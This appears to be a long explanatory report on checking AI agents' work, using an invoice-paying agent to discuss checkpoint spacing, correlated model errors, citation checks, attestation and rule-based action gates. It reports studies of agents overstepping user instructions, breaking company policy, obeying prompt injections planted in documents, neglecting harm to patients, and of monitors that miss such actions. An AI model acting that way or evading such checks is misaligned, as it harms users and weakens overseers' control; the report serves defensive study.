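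Error rates also vary during a job. Zhao and colleagues prove that the law still gives upper and lower limits on the expected cost if the chance of an error at each step stays between two known values, whatever happened in earlier steps. For example, a 16-step job with a one-call check after every 4 steps takes between 20.8 and 30.5 calls on average if the error rate stays between 1% and 10% per step. The steps need not be independent, but the error rate must also stay in that range after each rollback.

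That condition fails when an agent makes the same mistake on every attempt. If the invoice agent always misreads one supplier's invoices, a perfect check will reject the work forever and the expected cost is infinite. A company should therefore limit retries and then pass the job to a person. The software in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* counts how often it has restored each checkpoint without solving the task and excludes proven dead ends when choosing which one to restore next.

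### The test on GPT-6 Astra

Zhao and colleagues tested the law on chains of 16 calculations. Each step multiplied a number by one given constant, added a second and kept the last 16 digits, which became the next step's input. They estimated the model's error rate on one set of chains, then settled their predictions before running new chains.

Without checks, the predicted success rate was 0.951¹⁶, or about 45%. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 51 of 100 chains in a separate transfer set. On another 100 chains, with a check after every 4 steps, one chain failed, and the average chain used 25.2 model calls, against 16 for an unchecked run. The researchers had predicted that this spacing would use 25.2 calls, the fewest of any policy that kept failures below 10%.

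The extra nine calls are worth making in this setting. An unchecked run that succeeds half the time takes about 31 calls for each correct answer, and nobody knows which answers are correct. Voting among 15 answers at every step solved all six chains on which the researchers tried it, but it takes far more calls, 240 for a 16-step chain.

The segment check relied on a program that combined each segment's four calculations into one, so the check had only one calculation to verify. Multiplying by a₁ and adding b₁, then multiplying by a₂ and adding b₂, is the same as multiplying once by a₁a₂ and adding a₂b₁ + b₂. The 25.2 calls include a measured 0.874 calls per check but not the program's work. A program that can combine four steps can also combine all 16, which makes the agent unnecessary. Few office tasks have steps that combine so easily. The experiment therefore supports the law's prediction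 of how many calls are needed once a good check exists, but it gives no reason to expect that a check requiring little computation will be available.

A separate experiment used chains of 16 school-competition maths problems, where each answer fed into the next problem. The model received only the information needed for the current problem, and a second model call accepted or rejected its answer. This setup solved all 16 problems in each of 70 chains, compared with 64 chains when one call handled the whole chain and 65 when each step received the full history and no check. The comparison doesn't isolate the value of checking, because the checked version also worked from a shorter history.

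### Checks that make mistakes

Real checks miss some errors and reject some correct work. Zhao and colleagues give an exact formula for a check applied to each step, with the agent trying again after every rejection. Let m be the miss rate and f the false alarm rate. If each answer has to pass t checks that err independently, one attempt produces

- an accepted correct answer with probability a = (1 − ε)(1 − f)ᵗ
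- an accepted wrong answer with probability b = ε × mᵗ
- a rejection in every other case.

The checkpoint discards rejected answers, so the share of accepted answers that are wrong is b/(a + b). The agent needs 1/(a + b) attempts per step on average.

Suppose an AI model gets 5% of steps wrong, and a check misses 20% of errors and rejects 5% of correct answers. With one check, the chance that an answer is correct and accepted is 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, and the chance that it is wrong but accepted is 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01, so about 1.1% of accepted answers are wrong. With two checks, these chances fall to 0.857 and 0.002, and 0.23% of accepted answers are wrong. Over a 16-step job, the chance of accepting at least one error is 56% without checks, 16% with one check per step and 3.7% with two. If a check takes one model call, each accepted step needs on average 1 call without checks, 2.2 with one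 check and 3.5 with two. Two checks by the same AI model may miss the same errors, in which case the second adds much less.

Each check multiplies the odds that an accepted answer is wrong by m/(1 − f), which here is 0.20/0.95, or about a fifth. Repeating a check helps only if this fraction is below 1, meaning that the check accepts wrong answers less often than correct ones. A checker that approves 95% of correct answers and 95% of wrong ones leaves the odds unchanged, however often it runs.

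Imperfect checks that take few calls work well alongside reliable checks that take more. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, 5% of steps are wrong, an imperfect check takes 0.2 calls and misses 1% of errors, and a perfect check of a whole segment takes 2 calls. Over 1,020 steps, using only segment checks takes 1.81 calls per step at the best spacing. Using only imperfect checks takes 1.63, because each step needs two of them to keep the chance of a failed job below 5%. Combining one imperfect check per step with a perfect check every 51 steps takes 1.41 and leaves no errors.

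A 1% miss rate is optimistic for an AI checker. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 models with people who had labelled 8,509 steps from 1,000 agent runs as correct, neutral or wrong. The best model, a version of Google's Gemini 3 Flash, matched the human label on 81.6% of steps. It correctly located the first error, or correctly found none, in only 65.8% of runs. The researchers examined two models' mistakes in detail, and both models leaned towards calling steps correct, which raises the miss rate. Stronger models have come out since, but a company should still measure its checker on its own work before putting a miss rate into the formula.

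### Which steps to check

The law spaces checks evenly because it treats all steps alike. In practice some steps matter more, and a limited budget for checks is more effective when spent on those.

AI-based checks can be very expensive. In *Sherlock*, Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025) measured several methods, including asking a model to criticise its own answer, taking a majority vote and having models debate. Adding a single verifier to a single output increased the running time by up to 28.9 times and the cost by up to 53.2 times. These are the worst cases, and the model under test was a small Llama model from 2024, so the same verifiers would be cheaper relative to a more expensive worker. If each check were equivalent to 53 calls and the error rate were 4.9%, the checkpoint law would space checks about 15 steps apart, and each step would still require the equivalent of almost ten calls.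 Spending more didn't reliably improve results, and some verifiers lowered accuracy.

To find the steps most worth checking, Ro and colleagues planted faults in functioning workflows. They changed a step's instructions, removed part of the history it received or replaced its output with a faulty one, in proportions taken from an earlier study of real failures. They then reran the later steps and measured how much the final answer suffered. Across 15,000 runs of more than 100 workflows, faults in the last step did the most harm, because no later step could correct them. Faults in the first step did the second most, since a misread instruction affects everything that follows. Among the steps in between, those that combined more inputs were more vulnerable, while the number of later steps that used a step's output made almost no difference.

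With a budget for one verifier, Sherlock checks the last step. It places a second verifier at the first step and any others at the middle steps with the most inputs. This placement improved accuracy more than random or evenly spaced placement did at the same budget. For the invoice agent, the first verifier would check the payment request, the second would check the reading of the invoice, and the third would check the step that combines the order, the prices and the delivery record.

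But where agents first go wrong depends on the kind of task. Fan and colleagues found that many first errors in research tasks occurred at step 1, often because of a badly formed tool call. In customer-service conversations, the first error tended to come later, often when the agent broke one of the company's policies. A company can look through its own failed runs to see where the first errors tend to occur.

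In *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs*, a survey of research on agent workflows, Yue, Bhandari and colleagues (2026) conclude that checks are most worthwhile when they are meaningful and use few resources. One example is running a program's tests before an agent spends hours building on it. A resource-intensive AI review after every minor formatting step may only add delay.

Sherlock also reduces delay by letting the agent continue while a verifier works in the background. If the verifier changes the answer, the software discards the steps that depended on it and runs them again. This cut the average time to a fully verified result by 22% to 49% on three benchmarks, though it wasted some work. To avoid needless rollbacks, Ro and colleagues tried measuring how similar the old and new answers were. Text similarity worked fairly well for written answers but no better than chance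 for code and mathematics, where one changed character can matter, so Sherlock always rolls back when the verifier changes a code or mathematics answer.

### Actions that cannot be undone

Suppose the invoice agent's 16th step is a $50,000 transfer to a supplier, and a perfect check runs after it. If each step has a 1% chance of error, the agent makes an average of 0.17 failed attempts before one passes. Under the checkpoint law, each failed attempt uses 16 model calls and a check. But each may also have sent $50,000 to the wrong account, which would average about $8,700 per invoice. Rollback restores the company's records but does not recover the money.

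The check must therefore come before any irreversible action, whatever spacing the formula gives. A check made after the agent requests the transfer but before the transfer is executed can still cover all 16 steps. Whether a person should make that check, and when, is a separate question.

The law still applies to the stretches between these mandatory checks. With a 1% error rate and a check that takes one call, a single check before the transfer requires 20.0 calls per invoice in total. Adding another after step 8 lowers the total to 19.5, so the extra check saves only half a call. If the agent also emails the supplier at step 10, that email needs its own check before sending. The software should then save a new state immediately after the agent sends it, because rolling back to step 8 would make the agent send the email again.

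In *Atomix*, Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) tested this danger with a real mail and web-message service. They interrupted jobs in five ways, including tool failures, timeouts and a veto just before completion, so the final email should not have gone out. They tested each method on 500 such emails.

| Method | Wrong emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Undoing earlier actions with compensating ones | 400 |
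| Restoring a checkpoint and running again | 200 |
| Holding the email until the whole job passes | 0 |

Every method also delivered all 500 emails in a control set that should have gone out, so holding messages back did not block legitimate ones. In Atomix, the agent can make cancellable bookings immediately, but an email waits in a queue and Atomix tells the agent that it is queued. The result depends on labelling actions correctly as reversible or irreversible. When the researchers deliberately labelled the email as reversible, the software sent 300 of the 500 emails that should not have gone out.

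The check before an irreversible action should cover the steps that led to it as well as the action itself. In *Cordon*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that reads error logs containing a password-like key, summarises them and prepares a message to colleagues. Each step looks reasonable alone, but the message could reveal the key. Their system records which earlier results each step used, keeps file changes in a separate copy and holds outgoing messages until the whole task passes its rules. It stopped all 45 risky tasks in their test before any harm occurred. Approaches modelled on existing defences stopped 14 and detected another 5 only afterwards. The researchers built these tasks around the kinds of risk their rules address, so the result shows that the mechanism works on those risks but gives little evidence about unfamiliar ones.

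The checked action must also be the one that runs. A check offers no protection if the agent can change the account number afterward. Cordon records the exact changes it has approved and applies them only if they still match.

If a request to the bank times out, the transfer may or may not have gone through, and an automatic retry could pay the supplier twice. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes software that checks whether the intended effect has already happened before trying again. For the invoice agent, that means looking for the transfer in the bank's records.

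Checks cannot guarantee that two irreversible actions on separate systems will succeed or fail together. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that the first may succeed and the second may then fail permanently, unless both systems support a joint commitment. The invoice agent should therefore pay the supplier before it emails a confirmation. If the email fails, the supplier has the money but no message, which is easier to fix than a confirmation of a payment that never arrived.

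## What an AI's output should be checked against

A check before a payment offers little protection if it compares the payment with an unreliable source. Suppose the invoice agent is about to send $4,800 to an account ending in 4417. The payment will match the email that requested it, but a fraudster may have written that email.

### Five comparisons

| Checked against | For the invoice agent | How a wrong payment can still pass |
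|---|---|---|
| The same model, asked again | The model reviews the payment in a new conversation | It misreads a smudged figure the same way twice |
| A different model | Another developer's model reads the same invoice | Both models make the same mistake |
| Retrieved documents | Software finds the contract and related emails, and a model compares them with the payment | The document is missing, outdated, forged or about something else |
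| An executable test | A program multiplies quantities by prices and compares the totals | The test doesn't cover the part that is wrong, such as the account number |
| The authoritative record | The supplier file confirms the account number | The record is wrong or belongs to a different supplier |

Only a record is a trusted source, even if a document contains the same words, and a record is authoritative only for certain facts. A bank's ledger proves that a company made a payment but not that it owed the money, and a drug register shows that a drug has a licence but not that a patient needs it.

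A document search does not interrupt a chain of AI-only steps if a model then decides whether the retrieved passage supports the payment. A second AI's review does not interrupt the chain either.

### What independence means

For safety purposes, a check is independent if it seldom misses a wrong output.

A checker can have high overall accuracy and still miss many errors. Suppose an agent gets 5% of invoices wrong and a checker judges 95% of invoices correctly. If the checker misjudges exactly the invoices the agent got wrong, it catches none of the agent's errors.

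Two systems have correlated errors if they fail on the same cases more often than chance would produce. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, state exactly how much this matters when two models judge the same claims. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated. The share of false claims that both accept is

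p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If one model accepts 10% of false claims (p₁), a second accepts 5% (p₂) and their errors are unrelated, 0.5% of false claims get past both, so the second model misses 5% of the first one's errors. If the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.3, about 2.5% get past both, and the second model misses about 25% of the first one's errors, even though its overall accuracy is the same.

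### The case for AI checkers

Judging an answer is usually easier than producing one, just as checking a finished sudoku is easier than solving it. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) describes this as a recurring research finding, and many systems rely on it when they generate several answers and pick the best. An AI checker also costs little enough to run on every action. It can handle questions that no written rule covers, such as whether "clean up old branches" gives an agent permission to delete shared branches.

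The strongest results come from software development. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a second model reviews potentially harmful commands before they run. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary approval requests. They stopped it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tried to get synthetic attacks past the checker. After Anthropic strengthened the checker, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, and the improvement held on attacks Anthropic had not seen.

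A third test had an even better result but is weaker evidence of how well the checker works. In auto mode, none of 720 attempts to hijack three Claude models with planted instructions succeeded. But even without auto mode, such attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09% of the time, so the checker had almost nothing to catch.

Anthropic sells this product, and the commands in the trial were obviously dangerous. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a harder test of an earlier version. The checker missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, though with so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. It wrongly flagged 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

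The checker reads only the user's messages and the agent's commands, not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent could not persuade the checker to approve an action, and adding the extra text made the checker perform worse. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker detected the danger but wrongly judged that the user had authorised the action. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

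*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) reports that an AI reviews every proposed change to OpenAI's internal code and that over 80% of developers' reactions to its reviews are positive. The reviewer and the code generator are part of the same model. The reactions show that developers find the comments useful, but they don't measure how many errors the reviewer misses, because developers react only to the comments it makes.

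### Mistakes that models share

Using one AI model to check another works only if the checker catches the other's mistakes, and models make many of the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. Models from the same developer agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

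When one model grades another, the grader's own mistakes distort the results. A grader will mark a wrong answer as correct if it makes the same mistake itself, so the graders in the study overrated models weaker than themselves. They also underrated stronger models, because they sometimes marked correct answers as wrong.

The models Kim and colleagues tested, including Llama 3.1, are now old, but newer ones behave similarly. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026), 15 models answered 305 multiple-choice questions about Colombian law. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843, below the 0.905 of the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. At least one model chose the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote did not always select it.

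The comparison is a little unfair to voting because the weakest model scored 0.577, yet its vote counted as much as the best model's. Some of the shared failures also had ordinary causes, such as a question about a document that the researchers had not supplied. Similarly, in a payments office, all 15 models can miss that the goods never arrived if nobody gives them the delivery record.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimates how many independent opinions a panel of AI judges is worth. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation r, the formula is

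effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Kohli used nine AI judges from seven families of related models, with each family usually coming from one developer, to judge whether one sentence followed from another. The judges' average correlation was 0.391, so the nine were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for nine independent judges of the same accuracy.

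Part of this gap may come from the questions, because Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which people disagreed and took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. A panel with few effective votes can still be useful. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 judge configurations amounted to only about 2.6 effective votes, but together they outperformed every individual judge. In Kohli's study, however, the best single judge matched or beat the panel. A company would have to test its own panel to know whether it outperforms the best single judge.

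Choosing a checker from another model family, as is often advised, reduces the correlation between the two models' errors, but the benefit can be small. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models from five families and found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but lowered the share of false claims that both models accepted only from 9.8% to 8.9%. Roughly half of that share came from correlation and the rest from the models' individual error rates. A more accurate checker from the same family may therefore be the better choice.

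Those figures come from simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity, and the researchers had switched off written reasoning in the models that offer it. When the researchers tested the models' own yes-or-no answers, between 8% and 37% of what a typical pair both accepted was false on three of the datasets, compared with less than 3% on a dataset of simple facts. Agreement between models is therefore much stronger evidence on easy questions than on hard ones.

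*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) gives more encouraging evidence for mixing models. Song planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by a Claude model. Two separate reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7% and still missed 43%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, so the gain may come mostly from using a better reviewer rather than from mixing models. Song, the sole author, also had to exclude a batch of reviews of uncertain origin.

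Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Someone checking invoices, for example, would ask each model separately whether "the invoice total matches the order" and whether "the invoice total does not match the order". Only one can be true, so if two models each accept both statements, they have made the same mistake. On the harder datasets, this method proved that at least 2% to 11% of jointly accepted claims were false, but the real figures were much higher. It can't detect the more dangerous case in which both models confidently accept the false statement and reject the true one.

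### When no agent runs the check

A team of agents may also share a blind spot because each agent does its own part and none tests the whole. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model.

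With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the strongest model tested, the team's programs had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. With Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about one point. The teams using Mythos Preview were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it would harm patients, and to try to fix the harm once they noticed it. Across all the models, the single agent's advantage averaged 24 points, but shrank to 4 once the researchers accounted for those three behaviours.

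Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even when reviewers were instructed to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to name one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any file, and to give the whole team a written safety specification. The size of the gap is hard to predict, though. On a second task, recommending news articles, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. All five were Anthropic models, and both tasks were designed to put safety in conflict with another goal.

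If separate agents read, match and pay an invoice, each may leave checking the account number to the others. The surrounding software should therefore check it every time.

### Tests that a program can run

An executable test gives the same result however persuasive the agent's explanation is. If an invoice lists 40 chairs at $120 each but the total is $8,400 instead of $4,800, a program that checks the arithmetic stops the payment. Such tests also help AI reviewers. OpenAI found that its code reviewer caught more real problems and raised fewer false ones when it could run the code and read the whole code base.

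A test covers only the cases its author thought of, and that author is now often an AI. *VerifierBench* (2026) asked AI agents to write programs that check whether a task's solution is valid. In all 36 configurations, the programs were worse at accepting valid solutions than at rejecting invalid ones. Most of the wrongful rejections in the analysed records came from programs that rejected every solution they were given. The agents had tested some of these programs, but either only on solutions that the faulty check allowed or without confirming that the program could accept any solution.

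In a payments office, a test that rejects correct work would hold up good invoices, and staff would soon notice. Omissions are harder to notice because nothing on the page draws attention to them. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* examined AI-written lists of acceptable answers and found that most of the errors were missing entries. Before relying on a new test, a company should run it on old invoices it knows were correct and on copies with planted faults, including a changed account number.

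### Checking claims against documents

Much of what agents write can't be tested by running a program. Suppose an agent reports that "the supplier delivered 40 chairs on 3 March and offers a 5% discount for early payment". Software can split the sentence into two claims, search the company's files for evidence on each, and use a model to judge whether the evidence supports the claim. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI systems that retrieve documents, describes this process and estimates that it roughly doubles response time.

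*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) shows how such a system can score and repair a claim. The checking model answers whether the source supports the claim, and the software calculates

support = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

from the probabilities that the model gives to the two words. If the score is below a threshold, the software deletes the claim or replaces it with a passage from the source. It rejects any replacement that contains a number, date or name absent from the source. Deletion makes an answer look more accurate, but it can also remove something the reader needs, and the experiment did not measure completeness. An agent's report that omits the discount contains no false claim about it, and the company pays 5% too much.

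The method fails if the search doesn't find the right document. The model may also attach an irrelevant passage to a claim because its instructions require a source, an error that *SoK* calls false attribution.

In older American studies cited by Manrique and colleagues, general-purpose models such as GPT-4 gave false information on more than half of legal queries, while commercial legal research tools that retrieved documents answered wrongly 17% to 33% of the time. The studies tested different systems, so the difference is only a rough measure of what retrieval adds. Today's models are also much stronger.

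The checkers' error rates are uncertain because the standard tests contain mistakes. According to *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026), the people who labelled a widely used test set overlooked many false passages. A checker that correctly flags one of these passages is scored as having raised a false alarm.

### Citations: existence and support

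A citation implies that the source exists and that it supports the argument. Software can check whether the source exists by looking it up. Such checks are needed, since an audit found fabricated citations in 53 of the 4,841 papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026), which reports that audit, tests citation checkers on a collection of genuine and falsified references.

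| Checker | Falsified references caught | Genuine references wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 from memory | 84% | 41% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 97% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 from memory | 92% | 16% |
| Rule-based lookup, then Sonnet 4.6 for uncertain cases | 99% | 4% |

With access to databases, GPT-5.1 caught more fake references but also raised more false alarms. The model tended to flag a reference as soon as one search found nothing, even though the database might have lacked an entry for it. Results were best when ordinary software did the lookup and the model received only the references the software could not settle. The researchers developed that lookup tool alongside the test, so they treat its score as an upper limit.

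Even this checker would mostly raise false alarms where fakes are rare. If one reference in 100 is fake, it would catch 99 of the 100 fakes in 10,000 references. At its false alarm rate of 3.7%, it would also flag 366 of the 9,900 genuine ones. About four in five flags would be wrong, so a flag should lead to a closer look rather than automatic rejection.

In law, sources that don't support the argument are a much bigger problem than sources that don't exist. Manrique and colleagues also asked their 15 models for written legal answers, without internet access, and examined 5,140 citations of specific legal rules. Only 53.2% were correct. Another 45.2% cited a real rule that did not support the claim, and 1.6% cited a rule that does not exist. A perfect check of whether each rule exists would therefore have caught only about 3% of the bad citations (1.6 out of 46.8).

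An AI judge sorted the citations, and legal experts and students then checked a sample rule by rule. In 91% of cases, they agreed with the judge on whether an answer contained a bad citation. The models ranged from 23.1% correct to 90.3% for GPT-5.4. Models that can open the text of a law should do better, but someone still has to decide whether the text supports the argument, which can't be looked up in a register. A law firm can use software to confirm that every cited rule exists, but a lawyer should read the rules on which the case depends.

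### Confirming facts at their source

Most of the facts that matter for a payment are recorded in a register. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes institutional attestation, which makes an action depend on such facts. The idea comes from professions such as medicine, where a prescription for a controlled drug needs a verified patient record, a check for drug interactions and a valid licence, whatever the doctor's reasoning. Under this scheme, an AI agent can plan freely but cannot carry out the critical action itself.

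For the $4,800 invoice, the process has four steps:

1. The agent declares what it wants to do: pay invoice 1043, for $4,800, to supplier 208, at the account ending in 4417. A gatekeeper program gives this request a random identifier and lists the confirmations it needs.
2. The agent collects them. The supplier register confirms that supplier 208 is approved. The purchasing system confirms that the company ordered and received 40 chairs at $120 and has not yet paid for them. The bank-details file confirms that the account belongs to supplier 208. Each system signs its answer with a secret digital key, and the signature also covers the request identifier and an expiry time.
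3. The gatekeeper verifies the signatures, the identifier and the expiry times, and refuses the request if a confirmation is missing. It then applies a fixed rule to the confirmed facts.
4. If the rule allows the payment, the gatekeeper makes it or gives the agent a permit for that payment alone. It records the decision in a log that reveals any later tampering.

The agent can't forge the confirmations it delivers, because it doesn't hold the keys. Two AI models may both misread a smudged figure on an invoice, but the purchasing system won't repeat the error, because it never processed the invoice. The cause of the agent's mistake can't affect the check, so the check rarely misses this kind of error.

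The systems must be separate, because if all three copy their data from one supplier database, a single wrong entry can pass every check. Collecting several confirmations takes time, so Salfeld-Nebgen recommends the method for high-stakes actions and not for routine, high-volume ones. The paper presents a working prototype and examples from medicine and software, but no measurements of how many errors the method stops. The case for it rests on its logic and on the fact that human institutions have long used similar rules.

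### Stale records

A fact can change between the moment a system confirms it and the moment the payment goes out. Engineers call this the gap between time of check and time of use. The confirmation's expiry time limits how long this gap can be. If a supplier changes its bank details once every two years on average, there is about a 4% chance that a confirmation 30 days old is out of date. For a confirmation five minutes old, the chance is about one in 210,000. For facts that can change suddenly, such as a suspended licence, Salfeld-Nebgen suggests a very short expiry time or another check immediately before the action.

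A confirmation can be within its expiry limit and still rest on an outdated record. If a supplier reported a new account last month and nobody updated the file, a check against the file will produce a newly signed confirmation of the old account.

Short expiry times also don't prevent two agents from both paying the same invoice, because each can receive a fresh, true confirmation that it is unpaid before either pays. To prevent this, the purchasing system has to reserve the invoice for one request in the same operation that confirms it is unpaid.

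### Poisoned documents

Suppose a fraudster emails an invoice with a new account number and attaches a letter, on the supplier's letterhead, announcing the change. An agent that checks the invoice against the letter will find that they match. Three more copies in a shared folder are no further evidence if they all came from the fraudster. The letter may also contain hidden instructions for any AI that reads it, which is another reason Anthropic doesn't show tool results to its action checker.

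Attestation stops this payment as long as the email can't alter the bank-details file. The fraudster will then target the file. If a clerk or another agent updates it from the fraudster's letter, the next confirmation will be fresh and correctly signed, but the bank details will be wrong. The gatekeeper can verify who signed a statement but not whether it is true. Changing bank details is therefore also a critical action, and the company should confirm the change by calling the supplier on a number it had before the letter arrived.

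### A true fact about the wrong customer

Two customers are called Ana Ruiz, and one of them asks for a $300 refund. The agent looks up the other one and requests a refund for her. The sales system confirms that she exists, paid $300 for an order and has not received a refund for it. The money goes to the wrong person, even though everything the system confirmed is true and current.

The request identifier doesn't help here, because it prevents the agent from reusing a confirmation from a different request, and the agent collected all of these for this one. Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that the method can't verify that the declared action is what the person wanted. In a similar case from Anthropic's records, a user told an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name. That job existed, but it might have belonged to someone else.

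The gatekeeper should take the customer's identity from a source the agent can't influence. If Ana Ruiz asked for the refund while logged in to her account, the gatekeeper can read the customer number from that session and compare it with the one in the agent's request.

The agent can also declare the right customer and then ask a source about the wrong one. In Salfeld-Nebgen's prescribing example, the signed message contains the request identifier and the drug-interaction result, but not the patient or the drug. Unless the source reads those details from the declared request, an agent could ask about one patient and use the answer for another. Each confirmation should therefore include the details that were checked, as in "account 4417 belongs to supplier 208", so the gatekeeper can compare each one with the payment it is about to make.

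## Fixed rules that decide which actions may run

Confirming a fact protects a payment only if some software blocks the payment until the fact is confirmed. An action gate does this, using rules that people wrote in advance.

### How a gate differs from other controls

A company can write "never pay an account that is not in the supplier file" into the agent's instructions. The model will usually comply, but nothing stops the payment when it doesn't. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) gave an airline's written policy to a customer-service agent running on a mid-sized Gemma model. Of the 353 changes the agent made to bookings and other records, 66.3% broke a clause of the policy, usually because the customer had not confirmed the change. Even when one "yes" counted as confirmation for a whole batch of changes, 36.8% broke a clause. A stronger model might do better, but nothing outside the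 model would enforce its instructions.

A learned content filter is a model trained to score text or actions for danger. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested one in place of a gate. A model with 7 billion parameters scored each proposed action, and software blocked those with high scores. Successful attacks fell only from 45 to 30 in 949 runs, and the filter blocked nothing on travel tasks. Larger models judge far better, as Anthropic's tests of its command checker showed, but nobody can predict what a filter will do by reading its rule.

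A permission sets which tools or records an account may use, but an account with permission to make payments can also make wrong ones. A gate also checks the amount, the account number and what happened earlier. Yu and colleagues compared permissions and gates on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in the text an agent reads (an attack called prompt injection). Without a defence, 46.5% of the attacks succeeded and the agent completed 79.2% of ordinary tasks. Removing the tools that a task did not seem to need cut these figures to 11.8% and 58.3%. With a gate that checked the inputs of each request, no attack succeeded and the agent completed 70.8% of ordinary tasks.

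### One transfer, from request to decision

Suppose the invoice agent requests the same $4,800 payment to supplier 208's account ending in 4417. The request is typed, meaning each field accepts only one kind of value.

The gate first checks the format. An amount of "about $4,800" fails because it isn't a number. Next, the gate checks whether the agent is allowed to use the tool. The invoice agent may use the payment tool, but an agent that only answers suppliers' emails may not. The gate then applies the company's policy.

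| Condition | If it fails |
|---|---|
| The account number matches the bank-details file for this supplier | Block |
| The purchasing system shows that the goods were ordered and received, at a total equal to this amount | Block |
| Nobody has paid this invoice or started to pay it | Block |
| The comparison of invoice, order and delivery record finished before this request | Block |
| The amount is no more than $5,000 | Escalate |
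| The supplier's bank details have not changed in the past 30 days | Escalate |

The $4,800 payment meets all six conditions, so the gate allows it. A payment of $5,200 that met the other five would go to a person, whose judgement is a separate safeguard. If the account number ended in 9920, the gate would block the payment and return the failed condition to the agent so it could correct a mistake. When a request qualifies for both blocking and escalation, the gate blocks it. The gate also blocks any kind of request that no rule covers.

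The wording of a rule determines what happens when a fact is missing. "Block if the account is on the fraud list" lets every payment through if the list fails to load, whereas "Block unless the account is in the bank-details file" stops every payment if that file fails to load. Yu and colleagues therefore prefer the "block unless" form for approvals and authorisations.

Their gate takes facts only from tool results and the user's own messages. If planted text makes the agent claim "the user has approved this transfer", the gate ignores the claim. Each confirmation covers one attempt, so a retry needs a new one. Decisions took 3 microseconds on average and required no call to an AI model.

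*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) offers a small language for writing such rules. Each rule names an event that triggers it, the conditions to check and the response. In one example, a transfer triggers the rule, and if the recipient is not a verified family member, the system asks the user. A response can also be a corrective action, such as making a self-driving car keep a longer distance. This does more than block an action and is closer to what a backup controller does.

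### Limiting access before the work starts

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its task requires. The invoice agent needs to read orders and request payments, but it doesn't need to edit the bank-details file. Without that access, it can't change the file even if it makes a mistake or follows a planted instruction.

A sandbox is a closed environment that restricts which files, programs and network connections software can reach. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) puts the whole reasoning part of an agent in a sandbox, where it can contact only its language model and a separate program that checks and executes actions. At every start, the sandboxed part tries several things it should be unable to do, such as writing a file or opening an unauthorised connection. If any attempt succeeds, the system does not run.

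Both measures are fixed but coarse rules. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox permits email, a planted instruction can still make the AI send out confidential data in a plausible message. The sandbox either allows all email or blocks it, so someone has to add a rule about what may be sent.

### Rules written for each task

An agent that does many kinds of work needs different access for each, and nobody can write rules by hand for every request. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write the rules. The model reads the user's request before the agent has seen any outside text, and lists which tools the agent may call and with which inputs. Ordinary software then blocks any call the list doesn't allow.

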